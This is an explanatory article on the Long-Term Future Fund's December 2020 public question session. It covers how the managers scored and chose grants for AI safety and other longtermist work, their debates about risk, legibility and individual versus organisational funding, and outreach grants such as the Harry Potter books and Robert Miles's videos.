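# The Long-Term Future Fund's December 2020 "Ask Us Anything": How Its Managers Chose Grants and What They Regretted

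## The fund and its grants before December 2020

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) is a charitable fund that pools donations and makes grants to people and projects that aim to improve the long-term future, especially by reducing risks from advanced artificial intelligence. It is part of effective altruism, a movement of donors, researchers and charities trying to work out where money and effort do the most good. EA Funds, which in 2020 was still part of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), runs the LTFF and its sister funds. From 4 to 7 December 2020, the LTFF's managers took questions from the public on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. People asked how the managers chose grants, what they would not fund, and what they thought they had got wrong.

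The fund's donors mostly accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a leading moral priority. Few people can tell a promising AI safety researcher from an unpromising one, and finding out takes a donor more work than a small gift justifies, so the LTFF gives that work to a committee. Its members, the fund managers, read the applications, score them and recommend grants, and in 2020 they did this unpaid. CEA then checked that each recommended grant was legal and fit its charitable purposes before paying it. In the December session, the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) gave its balance as about $315,000 and its spending as roughly $1.5 million in each of the previous two years, or about half a million per round.

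The LTFF differed from Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), the largest funder in this area in 2020, by making small grants. Oliver Habryka, an LTFF manager who also ran the discussion site LessWrong, said in the session that Open Philanthropy very rarely made grants below about $300,000. Private donors could not easily make these grants themselves, because gifts to individuals, or to new groups without charity status, are usually not tax-deductible. CEA had set up a way to make such grants deductible, and the managers knew enough people to collect references quickly. Habryka thought that without Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of similar work, much more of the LTFF's money would have gone to established organisations.

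Many small grants to unproven people fail. The managers accepted this as part of hits-based giving, which means funding projects that will probably fail, since the few successes may make up for the failures. Adam Gleave, one of the managers, argued that employers avoid such risks for good reason, since firing people hurts morale and trial periods take up supervisors' time. A grant lets someone work independently for a while and build a portfolio that an employer can judge.

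Donors also like legible grants, meaning grants whose merits an outsider can judge from public information, such as a grant to a well-known university centre. In 2019 the fund made several grants that were not legible, to unknown researchers who had each impressed one manager in conversation.

### From one manager to a committee

Nick Beckstead, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, managed the fund in its early days. He made grants infrequently, mostly to established organisations, and one donor later asked why the fund had made none between March 2017 and July 2018.

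In 2018 a committee of five managers and two advisers took over the fund. It included Habryka, Matt Wage, Helen Toner and Alex Zhu. The new team made one round of grants and then held a public question session on 20 December 2018. Habryka said there that he would recommend a grant if his own view of what matters, and of whether the plan would work, favoured it. He would not score projects on a rubric, just as a start-up investor would not. He expected about half the money to go to large organisations and half to small projects, while another manager expected larger organisations to get 50 to 70 percent.

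The managers were already short of time. Habryka had spent about 12 hours on investigations for the first round, and another manager said the team had felt the time pressure strongly. One donor calculated that if five managers each gave 150 hours a year, at $300 an hour, their labour would be worth $225,000 a year, perhaps a quarter of what they were giving away.

### The April 2019 round

Applications for the next round had been open for about a month when the managers received an unexpected donation of about $715,000. They reopened applications for another two weeks. They then chose the grants through a mixture of independent votes and discussion (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019).

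They recommended 23 grants worth $923,150. Of that, $150,000 was for the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning skills, and $50,000 each was for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment group, and Ought, a non-profit trying to put alignment ideas into practice. The other 20 recommendations, with 73 percent of the money, were for individuals and small projects, a much larger share than either manager had predicted four months earlier. These recommendations included a biosecurity summit, a postdoctoral position in psychology, Robert Miles's videos on AI safety, and copies of a Harry Potter fan fiction for mathematics olympiad contestants.

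The manager most in favor of a grant usually wrote the explanation for it. Wage mostly wrote two or three sentences, while Habryka wrote at length because he thought funders in effective altruism gave applicants too little feedback. He said that some of his grants had arguments that were easier to defend in public, but that he had tried to explain what had actually persuaded him.

This meant publishing his doubts as well. He recommended $30,000 for Alex Turner, a doctoral student working on ways to limit an AI system's side effects on its environment, though he thought this line of research was very unlikely to make much progress on the core problems. He admired how Turner had taught himself the field, and he relied on the judgment of other researchers who thought better of the work. Without their endorsement, he would probably not have recommended the grant, or at least not one that large.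 He also recommended $10,000 for Orpheus Lummis to study machine learning and AI safety, and wrote that this was probably the recommendation he felt least confident about. He would have talked to Lummis more if he had had a little more time.

Zhu recommended grants of $30,000 each to three independent researchers. One reason he gave for each grant was that he learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked with the researcher. Zhu disclosed that one of the three, Anand Srinivasan, had been chief technology officer at a company the two of them had founded. Researchers at MIRI would judge the quality of the work.

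All this gave critics plenty of material, and the announcement drew more than 180 comments. Four recommendations, worth $138,000 between them, attracted objections from several people:

- The Harry Potter books ($28,000).
- Two grants, $40,000 in total, for people doing independent research or self-development without a specific project. Commenters complained that these rested on a manager's confidence in the person and little else.
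- $70,000 for the forecasting platform Metaculus. The round already had other forecasting projects in it, and some commenters thought a company like Metaculus should be raising investment instead.

Habryka answered questions in the thread and amended the entry about the books to make clear who would receive them. The write-ups already included his case for funding people without a fixed project. He argued that people entering the field through ordinary machine learning need time to study and reflect, or academic pressures will push them straight into making AI more capable. He also argued that researchers between jobs need enough money to look around, because people who are short of cash start optimising for next month's income. He was comfortable checking a $10,000 grant less thoroughly than a larger one, especially when it was unlikely to do harm. These seem like decent reasons to make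 such grants, but they don't help a donor judge whether a particular recipient is any good, which was the complaint.

Some readers later became less critical. Linch, a forum user who had originally found the round suspicious, wrote in the December 2020 thread that if he had ranked the most doubtful grants at the time, he would have missed quite a few that he now thought were good. He was moderately confident of this but warned that his memory was far from perfect. Jonas Vollmer, who by then headed EA Funds, still thought some of the grants had been poor.

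The fund's payout page gives smaller figures for the round, $875,150 and 21 grantees. The managers could only recommend grants, and two of the 23 they recommended never went through CEA, as the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) explains. Lauren Lee had asked for $20,000 to work on preventing burnout, but her request did not meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals. She submitted a revised version in the following round and the managers recommended it again, but CEA declined it as outside the fund's historical scope, and a private donor then funded it. A private donor also funded the $28,000 grant for the books before CEA had reached a decision. Subtracting these two grants from the recommended total gives exactly $875,150.

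### New managers and two rounds in 2020

Zhu left the committee early in 2020. Habryka later called this a great loss, because he thought pressure towards safer grants had greatly reduced the fund's expected value. In the April 2020 payout report (the fund's public list of a round's grants, with the managers' reasons), Habryka said he would spend less time on the LTFF because he had become less excited about what it could add.

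Wage, by now the chair, searched for people with backgrounds in AI safety and strategy. He appointed Gleave, a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, and Asya Bergal, a researcher at AI Impacts, a non-profit that studies how AI may develop. Each first worked one grant round on trial. In the same September 2020 report, the Long-Term Future Fund announced that Vollmer, previously one of its advisers, had joined CEA as head of EA Funds. He would make decisions on behalf of EA Funds and think about its longer-term strategy, and EA Funds might separate from CEA's core team within a year.

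That report listed eight grants from the regular cycle and four made outside it, totalling $394,200. The two largest, of $75,000 each, went to CHAI and AI Impacts, where the two new managers worked. Gleave took no part in the discussion or vote on the CHAI grant, and Bergal took no part in those on the AI Impacts grant. Another $50,000 went to the Center for Election Science, which campaigns for approval voting, which lets voters mark as many candidates as they like. The managers wrote that they would keep focusing on individuals and small projects, where they thought the fund had an advantage over larger funders. In this batch, though, organisations received more than half of the money.

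The November round drew three times as many applications as the round before, and twice as many high-quality ones. The Long-Term Future Fund (2020) tentatively attributed this to better outreach, particularly through the job board and newsletter of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity. Gleave put the number of good applications only 20 to 50 percent above the long-term trend, and cautioned that scores from different rounds are not directly comparable. The managers made ten grants worth up to $355,000, plus a grant of up to $150,000 outside the cycle for Richard Ngo, a former DeepMind engineer, to do a doctorate on the analogy between human intelligence and artificial general intelligence.

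The biggest grant in the regular cycle was $100,000 for Vanessa Kosoy's work on a mathematical theory of AI alignment. Habryka was more excited about it than about any other grant that round, although he did not fully understand her research agenda and relied mainly on references. The smallest grant, $3,579, paid for a study of how long institutions such as universities and religious orders survive. Roughly 70 percent of the money, counting Ngo's grant, went to work on AI.

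In November the fund also made its first anonymous grant, of up to $40,000, to a doctoral student in AI safety whose university salary was so low that it interfered with the research. The student strongly preferred not to be named in a public report. Gleave conceded that anonymity makes it harder for donors to hold the managers to account, so the managers asked Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher with no ties to the fund, to review the decision. Shah thought the grant was clearly good enough to fund.

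The table compares the three rounds. It includes the grants made outside the regular cycle and counts CaSPAR, a summer programme for students in Cambridge, as an organisation.

| Round | Grants | Total | Share to organisations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2019, as recommended | 23 | $923,150 | 27% |
| September 2020 | 12 | $394,200 | 57% |
| November 2020 | 11 | up to about $505,000 | 6% |

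Each round has so few grants that two or three large ones change the percentages substantially. Gleave said in the session that the mix depended heavily on who happened to apply and did not represent the managers' view of how effective altruism as a whole should divide its money.

### How the session worked and who answered

The managers had promised the Ask Us Anything session in September, along with a document on their grantmaking process, partly because donors and applicants had asked for more openness. In the opening post, they invited questions about evaluation, plans and complaints, and asked readers what purpose the fund should serve beyond making good grants. Readers could email confidential points, and questions about individual November grants belonged in a separate thread. The Long-Term Future Fund thread eventually reached 153 comments.

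The post named five managers (Wage, Toner, Habryka, Gleave and Bergal) and two advisers, Beckstead and Nicole Ross, with Vollmer giving occasional advice. Habryka, Gleave and Bergal answered for the committee. Vollmer also commented often, and several times reminded readers that he was not a manager. Where an answer has lost its signature, its author can usually be identified from replies that address the author by name, or from the comment histories of Gleave and Bergal (who posts as abergal). None of the answers identified this way came from Wage or Toner.

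So the session gives the views of three of the five managers, and the chair is one of the two missing. Both absent managers had briefly explained some of their decisions in payout reports. In April 2019 Toner wrote about a $17,900 grant for a workshop on careers in AI governance. She agreed with the organisers that the field was immature and hard to enter, and called their plan a promising way to help people orient themselves. In November 2020 she wrote about a $24,000 grant for Nick Hollman's work on AI in the courts, an early project of a new group called the Legal Priorities Project. Wage's entries that autumn covered the voting reform grant and the study of long-lived institutions.

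The thread stayed open after the advertised four days ended on 7 December. Linch then asked about risky and hard-to-explain grants, and his exchanges with Gleave, Habryka and Vollmer are among the frankest in the thread.

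## How the managers said they chose grants

### Scores and the funding bar

In 2018 Habryka had refused to score projects on a rubric, but by December 2020 the managers were scoring each application from −5 to +5, with 0 meaning no impact. The fund averaged these scores and funded applications whose average reached the bar, which Gleave gave as 2.5. He considered any score of 2.0 or above good, so some good applications fell just below the bar.

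Vollmer thought this mechanism was close to optimal, because it allows an excited minority to make a grant that most of the committee would turn down. Some made-up scores show how far that goes. Suppose all five managers score two applications:

- Application A gets 5, 2, 2, 2 and 2. The average is 2.6 and it passes, even though four of the five managers put it below the bar.
- Application B gets 5, 2, 2, 2 and −1. The average is 2.0 and it fails.

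One enthusiastic manager can get a grant approved only if the others already like it fairly well. The five scores have to add up to 12.5, so if one is a 5, the other four need to average about 1.9. Averaging also gives opponents more influence than enthusiasts, because a score can be at most 2.5 points above the required average of 2.5 but as much as 7.5 points below it. It therefore takes three scores of 5 to offset one of −5.

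Gleave wasn't sure whether the fund should look for consensus or back anything that at least one manager was excited about. The choice matters only if the managers disagreed sharply. One of them later said that they did, and that quite a few grants that seemed marginal to some managers seemed pretty negative to others, particularly the more experienced ones. Gleave suggested checking how past grants with widely spread scores had turned out.

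The managers funded whatever met their standard, without explicitly considering how much money they had. One of them guessed that the fund could spend about $2 million over the next year at the same standard, half a million more than in each of the previous two years. If donations outran good applications, the managers would tell donors and might lower the standard after checking with the largest donors. In December 2020, the fund seemed closer to running short of money, with a balance smaller than the cost of one normal round.

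The Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023) described fictional grants that the fund might make at different levels of income. By then the bar had risen to 2.9, from between 2.0 and 2.5, and Application A would have failed. One manager now investigated and scored each application first, and others might add scores. With only two scores, a 5 and a 1 average 3.0, enough to pass, so one enthusiastic manager had much more influence than on a committee of five. A later post, the Long-Term Future Fund's *The Grant Decision Boundary*, gave lightly fictionalised cases that the managers had narrowly accepted or rejected.

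Vollmer put the 2020 acceptance rate at roughly 15 to 30 percent, excluding obvious rejections. The person asking had wanted separate figures for people moving into AI safety and for independent AI safety researchers, but Vollmer didn't have them. He first estimated that an application for a well-developed project would take 30 to 60 minutes, then decided that one to four hours was more realistic.

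### Why applications failed

Habryka said the most common problem was that a project had little to do with the long-term future, and gave the example of a local charity that helps people recycle more. Many of these applications read as if the applicant had sent the same text to lots of funders.

Bergal explained why she rejected the rest. Usually she thought the project would not do enough for the long-term future even if it went well. Less often, she lacked evidence that the applicant could carry it out. Some applicants wanted to answer a question she thought unimportant, or had picked an unpromising way to answer an important one. Others proposed a solution that did not address the main obstacle to solving the problem, or wanted to write for an audience that she expected to dislike the result. Some projects were worth funding only if done exceptionally well, and the applicant had neither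 a track record nor a reference she trusted. She had also seen applications from people who wanted to do movement-building but with whom several others had reported bad experiences.

Vollmer said the fund had turned down even experienced professionals and a professor with tens of thousands of citations, because their plans seemed designed for some other goal. He thought it would be a suspicious coincidence if such a plan were also excellent for the long-term future. Gleave was wary of organisations that wanted to gain influence first and decide later how to use it, since a donor can't tell whether they will follow through. Bergal was unenthusiastic about general scientific progress, climate change mitigation and most self-improvement projects.

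Gleave saw more variation in scores within cause areas than between them. The voting reform grant that autumn was a partial exception. The Center for Election Science could have used much more than $50,000, but the managers held back mainly because they were unsure whether better voting helps the long-term future.

#### Projects that could do harm

A commenter asked which projects the managers thought could make things worse. Bergal listed six kinds:

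- Projects that speed up a risky technology without speeding up the matching safety work by more.
- Projects that put a team in charge of an area, or of coordinating it, when the next team to come along would have been better.
- Careless contact with policymakers, which could put them off longtermism or lead them into bad decisions that are hard to reverse.
- Movement-building that gives a bad first impression.
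- Projects likely to attract a lot of controversy or bad press.
- Projects that would make a second attempt harder if they failed. After a botched programme for high-school students, for example, parents would be less willing to trust the next one.

Ozzie Gooen, another commenter, thought the worry about a mediocre team blocking a better one was a warning sign about the community. He said companies assemble imperfect teams quickly and move people elsewhere if the project fails, whereas people seem to expect a non-profit to last forever, so they have to be very sure before starting one. Bergal agreed, and suggested that a safety net for founders might make it easier to close projects down. She said few projects would be actively harmful, and that the shortage of projects with a real chance of success was the bigger constraint. Vollmer added that careful risk-taking would not count against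 an applicant and might help.

The caution about policymakers caused an argument later. In *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund*, weeatquince (2022), a forum user who had received a policy grant in 2019, complained that the fund advertised for policy work but almost never funded it, especially when the project was new. One manager largely accepted this description, could think of three grants in the previous year that involved dealing with policymakers, and endorsed keeping a high bar for them. Policy applicants were therefore right to expect a harder time, which the fund's advertising had not mentioned.

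#### Newcomers and advertising

Bergal was much more relaxed about people entering AI safety from other fields. A physicist asked whether he would need a record in safety research, and she said no. For someone with a technical doctorate, she considered whether their work was impressive in its own field, what references thought, whether the proposal showed an understanding of the topic, and her own impression after talking to the person. She argued that if the newcomer turned out to be good, the fund had "in some sense paid for a whole lifetime" of AI safety research.

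The qualifier "in some sense" is important, because other funders would pay for most of that lifetime, and some of these people would have entered the field without a grant. But it seems right to measure the grant by what the fund might learn from it. A few months' salary is a small price for finding out whether someone can do the work, even if the applicant's first project has little value in itself.

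Finding such people required advertising, which also gave the managers more weak applications to read. Gleave said that the November 2020 round had brought the highest number of good applications yet, but that the percentage of good ones had dropped. If a round grew from 50 applications with 10 good ones to 100 with 15, for instance, the managers would have to read 50 more applications to find five more good ones. The percentage probably dropped because advertising reaches people further from the field. One manager noticed many applicants with little connection to the longtermist community and said that their projects did not meet the bar for funding, though some were novel and promising. Gleave wanted more applications but warned against indiscriminate outreach, because the managers were already short of time. He was more excited about active grantmaking, which means seeking out or commissioning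 projects instead of waiting for applications.

### Individuals and organisations

All but one of the regular grants in November 2020 went to individuals. Habryka said this was mainly because larger funders left a gap for grants of this size, but he also thought that much of the intellectual work suited single researchers or very small teams. He argued that many people should explore many directions, and that online forums let them contribute without an organisation.

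He also doubted that the managers could supervise organisations. If a group they had helped to start grew to a budget of $1 million a year, they wouldn't have the capacity to judge whether it deserved the money. Three organisations at $500,000 each would also use up almost all of the fund's annual budget. He preferred that the LTFF act like a venture fund, with other funders taking over as projects grew. Gleave was more hopeful that the fund could learn to handle both small and large grants, perhaps by splitting the committee into a team for each.

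The managers disagreed more about where people do their best work. Gleave thought it was hard to do great research alone, and he wanted a compelling case that no organisation would be a good fit for someone before funding them to work independently. He said that some other managers, whom he didn't name, thought independent researchers tended to be more productive, partly because academic and industrial labs have bad incentives. Habryka had made a similar complaint about academic pressure in 2019.

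Gleave still voted for many of these grants because he thought they would support talented people until organisations had room for them, and some recipients might found organisations themselves. In his view, most AI safety organisations could grow only 10 to 30 percent a year while still mentoring people properly. A group of 20 could add only two to six people a year, however many good candidates applied. His median guess was that organisations would catch up with the supply of talent in three to seven years, and that the share of grants to individuals would then fall.

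Linda Linsefors, who was working on support for independent researchers, thought Gleave inferred too much from whether someone could get hired. She argued that AI safety had so few entry-level jobs that failing to get one was weak evidence about a person's ability. Bergal agreed, and Gleave largely did too. He often saw doctoral applicants rejected who he was sure would have got an offer a few years earlier. Gleave wanted to address the shortage by helping organisations grow faster, but Linsefors expected loose networks of researchers to grow more flexibly. She pointed out that the founders of the existing organisations had had no AI safety mentors themselves. Gleave said he would become more excited about independent research if he saw flourishing communities of that kind.

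Linsefors's evidence is weakened by the fact that the founders she had in mind are the ones who succeeded. But to act on Gleave's preference, a manager also has to know whether an applicant would do better in a job. As another forum commenter has objected, applicants know much more than a busy grantmaker about their own psychology and their fit with particular organisations.

Gooen questioned the growth limit. He said that because there was only one large funder, people had reason to design organisations that work well when small. He could imagine engineering-heavy groups, such as one managing data on biological risks, spending $10 million to $100 million a year. Gleave replied that new research fields are particularly hard to grow quickly, because people learn research through something like an apprenticeship. He doubted that better-organised mentoring could more than double the growth rate.

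The gap in small grants lasted until at least 2023, when Habryka said in another question session that Open Philanthropy still wasn't set up to handle the LTFF's volume of grants (Long-Term Future Fund, 2023). The shortage of organisations lasted too. In 2026 the managers closed the LTFF, and EA Funds launched a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, arguing that the field had plenty of ways to develop people and far fewer ways to start organisations. Gleave's forecast of three to seven years runs to the end of 2027 and doesn't look good so far, though EA Funds was mostly worried about absorbing a coming influx of money, which is a somewhat different problem from absorbing talent. The new fund still plans to make small grants, typically below $150,000, to individuals as well as organisations.

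### Risk and legibility

Gordon Worley, a forum user who expected to have a large sum to donate, thought the managers were too cautious, especially with applicants they didn't know well. The reply, apparently from Gleave, was that the fund was fairly close to risk-neutral, meaning it judged grants by their expected value and didn't penalize them for being risky. About twice as many people complained that the fund took too many risks as too few, though they might not be typical donors.

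The managers held back when a project might do significant harm. They were thinking of the unilateralist's curse, in which several funders can each launch a harmful project and only one has to misjudge it for the harm to happen. According to an estimate in the "Ask Us Anything", this concern affected less than 10 percent of decisions and came up more often in community building, biosecurity and policy.

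On this account, the managers' apparent caution came mostly from low expectations. They needed strong evidence that a particular project would affect the long-term future, because few do. If many did, someone would already have dealt with the biggest risks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a $50,000 project would do $1 million worth of good if it succeeded. A grantmaker who gives it a 10 percent chance expects $100,000 of benefit and funds it, while one who gives it a 2 percent chance expects $20,000 and turns it down, even without being averse to risk.

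An outsider who sees only the rejection can't tell which kind of funder made it. Finding out would require checking how rejected projects turned out, which, according to the answer, nobody had done systematically. The managers knew of no rejected project that had gone on to do really well, but they would hear about one only if somebody else had funded it.

Linch Zhang, who later joined the fund, looked at the accepted grants instead. None of the grants in the three 2020 reports seemed obviously bad to him, and he felt moderately confident in disagreeing with only one. He thought that if the managers were using private information and careful thought, some of their choices should look odd to a donor who had neither. He therefore suspected that they were partly choosing grants that would look good to informed donors at first glance.

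He preferred something like a rule at Open Philanthropy. As he summarised it, the organisation's two main decision-makers had to support half of a grantmaker's grants, and had to be able to imagine supporting another 40 percent if they knew more. The grantmaker had more discretion over up to 10 percent.

Gleave answered by arguing for grants that donors can understand. He said organisations generally work better when someone can hold them to account, which donors can't do if they don't understand the grants. Those donors will also, quite reasonably, give less, so a fund making grants that are hard to understand may do more good per dollar but have fewer dollars to spend. A fund that newcomers can trust may also help the community grow. He said he voted much as he would with his own money, though he was stricter about conflicts of interest, and that his taste was more conservative than some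 other longtermists'. When a grant needed too much context to explain publicly, the managers could sometimes refer it to a private donor.

Another commenter, MaxRa, suggested that reviewing how grants had turned out would hold the managers to account better than publishing reasons in advance. This seems like the best reply to Gleave's first point, because it would leave the managers free to make odd-looking grants. But it depends on follow-up, which the fund did little of at the time.

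Vollmer thought the fund might be slightly too risk-averse, and both he and Gleave raised the idea of splitting it into a legible fund and one that relied on the managers' judgment. Neel Nanda, another commenter, liked the idea. He didn't feel comfortable recommending EA Funds to friends outside the community, but would have been sad to see the LTFF become tamer to please them. However, he noted that Open Philanthropy already supported the well-known organisations that a legible fund would choose, so new donations might just replace its money. Vollmer proposed telling donors this openly.

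The managers disagreed about whether the fund had a problem. Habryka was the most critical. He thought the fund had lost much of its value because of pressure towards safer grants, though he was reasonably optimistic that this would change.

This kind of pressure increased in later years, and some of it came from CEA, the fund's legal home. One manager wrote in *Closing the LTFF* (2026) that many of the grants they had been most excited about also created the most legal risk for CEA. These included grants to individuals, to for-profit companies and for work close to policy. Over time, this manager had started deciding what to consider partly by what CEA could handle, and thought CEA's position in this tradeoff was reasonable.

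The managers planned to distribute up to three-quarters of the remaining money themselves, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new funding programme Habryka had started. In this programme, evaluators rank projects, and each funder chooses how much to defer to each evaluator. A funder who trusts one evaluator can therefore back that evaluator's favourite project even if the others dislike it, which the LTFF's averaging made very difficult.

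### Methods from mainstream philanthropy

In 2025 the head of an advocacy group in Washington criticised AI safety funders, including the LTFF, for ignoring how ordinary foundations choose grants. The LTFF had rejected his group's application with a standard letter, and the group had stopped work for lack of money. He had spent five years helping to run grant competitions for homelessness services, which were scored using written rubrics. For example, a housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing the apartments it had promised and up to three for enrolling its clients in health insurance. Applicants knew the criteria in advance and could see afterwards why they had won or lost.

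He called the LTFF's scores a step in the right direction, but said that they only turned a subjective judgment into a number. If the managers leaned towards research and away from political advocacy, as he believed, the scoring would not correct this. When he asked one manager about formal criteria, the manager replied that no functional fund in the world had them, and that the LTFF deliberately included people with different principles. The claim about other funds is wrong, as the homelessness competitions show. The managers' different principles are a better defence, although each manager could still publish their own criteria, as the critic suggested.

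How much a rubric would have helped the LTFF is harder to say. A housing funder can count apartments and soon learn whether anyone lives in them, but nobody can measure how much a young researcher has reduced the risk from AI. The critic himself complained that funders get almost no feedback on whether AI governance work succeeds. He didn't want them to follow the points mechanically, though. They could overrule the total if they wrote down why, which would at least expose a manager who kept making exceptions for the same kind of project.

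The critic had also advised the fund to hire more staff, using recruiters if the managers had no time. Habryka replied that very few competent people wanted to make grants full-time, though many would do it for about ten hours a week. Checking a part-timer's judgment takes as long as checking a full-timer's, but the fund gets perhaps a quarter as much work in return. Part-timers also tend to leave sooner, and worries about self-dealing make it hard to offer them competitive pay. The critic asked why the fund couldn't hire experienced staff from ordinary foundations to examine budgets and performance targets, and leave the technical questions to part-time advisers. Habryka's points about recruitment don't answer that question or explain the lack of written criteria.

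Funders still disagree about what grantmaking is short of. Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* said that most of the money philanthropists hoped to spend on AI safety was held up because there were so few advisers, and expected a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year. *Closing the LTFF* put less weight on adding evaluators' hours than on noticing important things that others had missed. Its author thought that people who spend most of their time on research, policy or running organisations are better placed to do this than full-time grantmakers, but EA Funds chose a full-time team for the LTFF's successor. Some of the LTFF's managers planned to continue part-time at the ARM Fund. That fund's *Our grantmaking process* lists criteria, including a clear account of how a project will reduce risk, though its managers will still fund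 a project with a vaguer case if they think it is good enough.

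## Outreach and explainer projects

An explainer project presents existing ideas to a wider audience, for example through books or videos. In April 2019 the managers recommended grants for two such projects. A private donor, rather than the fund, paid for the first. The managers renewed the second with a larger grant in 2020, and there is now enough data on it to test some of what they said about outreach in the December session.

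### Books for olympiad contestants

Mikhail Yagudin asked for $28,000 to give away copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan fiction in which Harry studies magic as a scientist would. The books were for contestants at the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad in Kyiv and the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad in Saint Petersburg. The request came to roughly $43 for each of about 650 contestants. Habryka asked how the book affects its readers, whether olympiad contestants are the right readers, and whether the team could carry out the plan.

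In the Long-Term Future Fund's announcement, he wrote that many of the community's top people had found the community through the book, including some of the fund's managers and some of that round's grant recipients. He thought the book taught scientific thinking unusually well because its characters form hypotheses, make predictions and drop the hypotheses when the predictions fail, and because attentive readers can work out the plot before the end.

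He thought contestants were a very promising audience because olympiads select strongly for intelligence and most contestants haven't yet chosen a university. He was wary of putting social pressure on minors, but the olympiads' organisers would hand out the books as prizes, and he expected them to know how to protect the students.

Habryka called the team the weakest link in his argument. He didn't know Yagudin and had no strong endorsement of him. He was reassured that Yagudin was coordinating with the people behind the book's Russian printing and with SPARC, a summer programme for mathematically talented teenagers that also gave away books of this kind. He also thought the plan had little potential for harm.

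Several people objected to the grant at the time. Habryka argued for it by pointing out that many people who had joined the community had read the book, but a donor needs to know how many people who receive a copy will go on to work on the long-term future. Hundreds of thousands of people had already read it, mostly for pleasure, so the proportion is presumably tiny. Those readers had also chosen the book themselves, while a contestant who gets it as a prize may never open it. Still, the grant cost about as much as one of that round's grants to an independent researcher, so one good researcher who would otherwise have done something else could have justified it.

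### Robert Miles's videos

For the second project, the fund gave Robert Miles $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. In his application, Miles wrote that he wanted to show technically minded young people that AI safety is full of hard, open problems and is a real field with job openings. He also wanted to give researchers something to share in place of technical documents that people wouldn't read.

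Miles's own YouTube videos then averaged about 20,000 views, and those he made for Computerphile, a popular computer science channel, often passed 100,000. Habryka knew of nobody else working on the long-term future who had seriously tried to get good at making videos. He liked that Miles presented alignment as a technical problem, didn't divide researchers into good and bad camps, and asked researchers which concepts needed better explanations. Miles was trying to interest future researchers, and Habryka didn't think he sacrificed accuracy for a bigger audience.

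The managers gave Miles another $60,000 in September 2020, for more videos and for helping AI safety organisations with communication. By then his average views had grown about fivefold. Habryka wrote in the fund's report that he wouldn't be surprised if more than 15 percent of the people who had discovered AI alignment in the previous year had done so through Miles's channel, though he said he was very uncertain how much engagement the views represented.

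He also said the grant could do harm, because rapid growth might make the field harder to coordinate, spread bad ideas, or bring in too many people without the talent or background to contribute. He put the chance that growth was currently bad for the field at 5 percent or more. If the chance is 5 percent and growth is otherwise good, the harm would have to be 19 times as large as the benefit to cancel it out on average.

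Habryka trusted Miles to take appropriate action if this kind of outreach proved harmful. That would limit the damage from later videos, but Miles couldn't remove the people who had already joined.

### Growing the community

Gleave also worried about growth. In the December session, he opposed movement-building that gained numbers at the cost of quality or diversity. A community tends to recruit people who resemble its first members, so an early mistake about whom to attract would be hard to correct. He thought the community was already too narrow. For instance, it had too few people with a background in history, which seemed critical for understanding long-term trends. Most members were utilitarians, although the case for protecting the future holds up under many moral theories. The community had also attracted a disproportionate number of introverts, which he thought was probably an accident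 of where it had recruited.

He still backed Miles, because most people had come across only poor explanations of AI risk. On that reasoning, an accurate video can do some good even if nobody who watches it changes careers.

Bergal agreed with Gleave about putting quality before quantity, though she said she could be wrong, in which case she would fund more movement-building. She thought it possible that good research attracts more people than work labelled as movement-building, and that such work might even do net harm. Gleave similarly thought the best way he knew to reach established researchers was to do good technical work showing that a problem exists and can be solved, and to explain it clearly. He thought better publicity for AI safety papers might help, as it had for companies like DeepMind and OpenAI, but warned that many academics hate that sort of self-promotion.

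Bergal's list of ways a project could do harm included bad first impressions and failed school programmes. The olympiad grant carried a little of the second risk, since Yagudin had offered to add a leaflet about effective altruism and rationality to the books. But a prize from the olympiad's organisers is very different from the large-scale school programme Bergal had in mind.

Bergal was much keener on advertising. Gooen had proposed advertising campaigns that could usefully absorb millions of dollars, and buying the rights to important books to market them. Bergal saw a big opportunity in better-targeted marketing that could scale, and wanted to fund someone who would do it thoughtfully. In what she called a total guess, she suggested that people had neglected such ideas because they expected longtermism to grow slowly, like an academic field. She later moved to Open Philanthropy, where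 she and Claire Zabel put out a call for outreach and community-building projects, according to a later post by the organization.

Marketing at this scale may conflict with her worry about first impressions, because most of the people it reaches will get their first impression from the advertisement. Targeting helps control who sees it, but someone still has to write an advertisement that doesn't put off the people the field most wants.

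#### Distillation, translation and awareness-raising

The managers had fewer reservations about distillation, summarising and clarifying existing research so that other people can use it. Gleave cited it as an example of work that other funders and research groups tend to miss. That autumn he had praised AI Impacts for studying fairly obvious questions that nobody else had, partly by summarising existing sources, and noted that academics get little credit for such work.

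Habryka thought distillation was especially neglected. He attributed most of Rohin Shah's impact at CHAI to distillation and field-building rather than to new research. That work included a newsletter on alignment research and a long summary of the field's progress in 2018 and 2019. Because Shah was about to leave, Habryka was unsure about CHAI's future impact. Distillation also mostly avoids the problem Gleave was worried about, because its readers are already interested in the subject. A good summary makes them more productive without changing who is in the community.

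Translation does bring in new people. In April 2019 the managers recommended $50,000 for the team behind Kocherga, a community centre in Moscow. Russian enthusiasts had translated the Harry Potter book and a long series of essays on rationality, and had crowdfunded and distributed more than 7,000 printed copies of the book. Habryka was impressed but somewhat concerned that he knew of no major insights or unusually talented people from this community, though he suspected the language barrier kept him from hearing about them. He expected most of the intellectual progress he could evaluate to happen in English, so he cared most about how talented Russians would make contact with researchers elsewhere. For that purpose, a translated book is useful mainly for finding people who will later work in English.

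The fund received few biosecurity applications, and the proposals for raising awareness were weak. By December 2020, nine months into the pandemic, general awareness-raising seemed unlikely to add much.

### What the views were worth

Nuño Sempere, who reviewed the fund's early grants in 2021, found that nine of Miles's videos had averaged 107,000 views, and put the cost at about 7 cents a view. That implies a total cost of around $67,000, but the two grants came to $99,000, or about 10 cents for each of the 963,000 views. The 10-cent figure may be a little too high, because the second grant also paid for Miles's help to other organisations, and people still watch the old videos.

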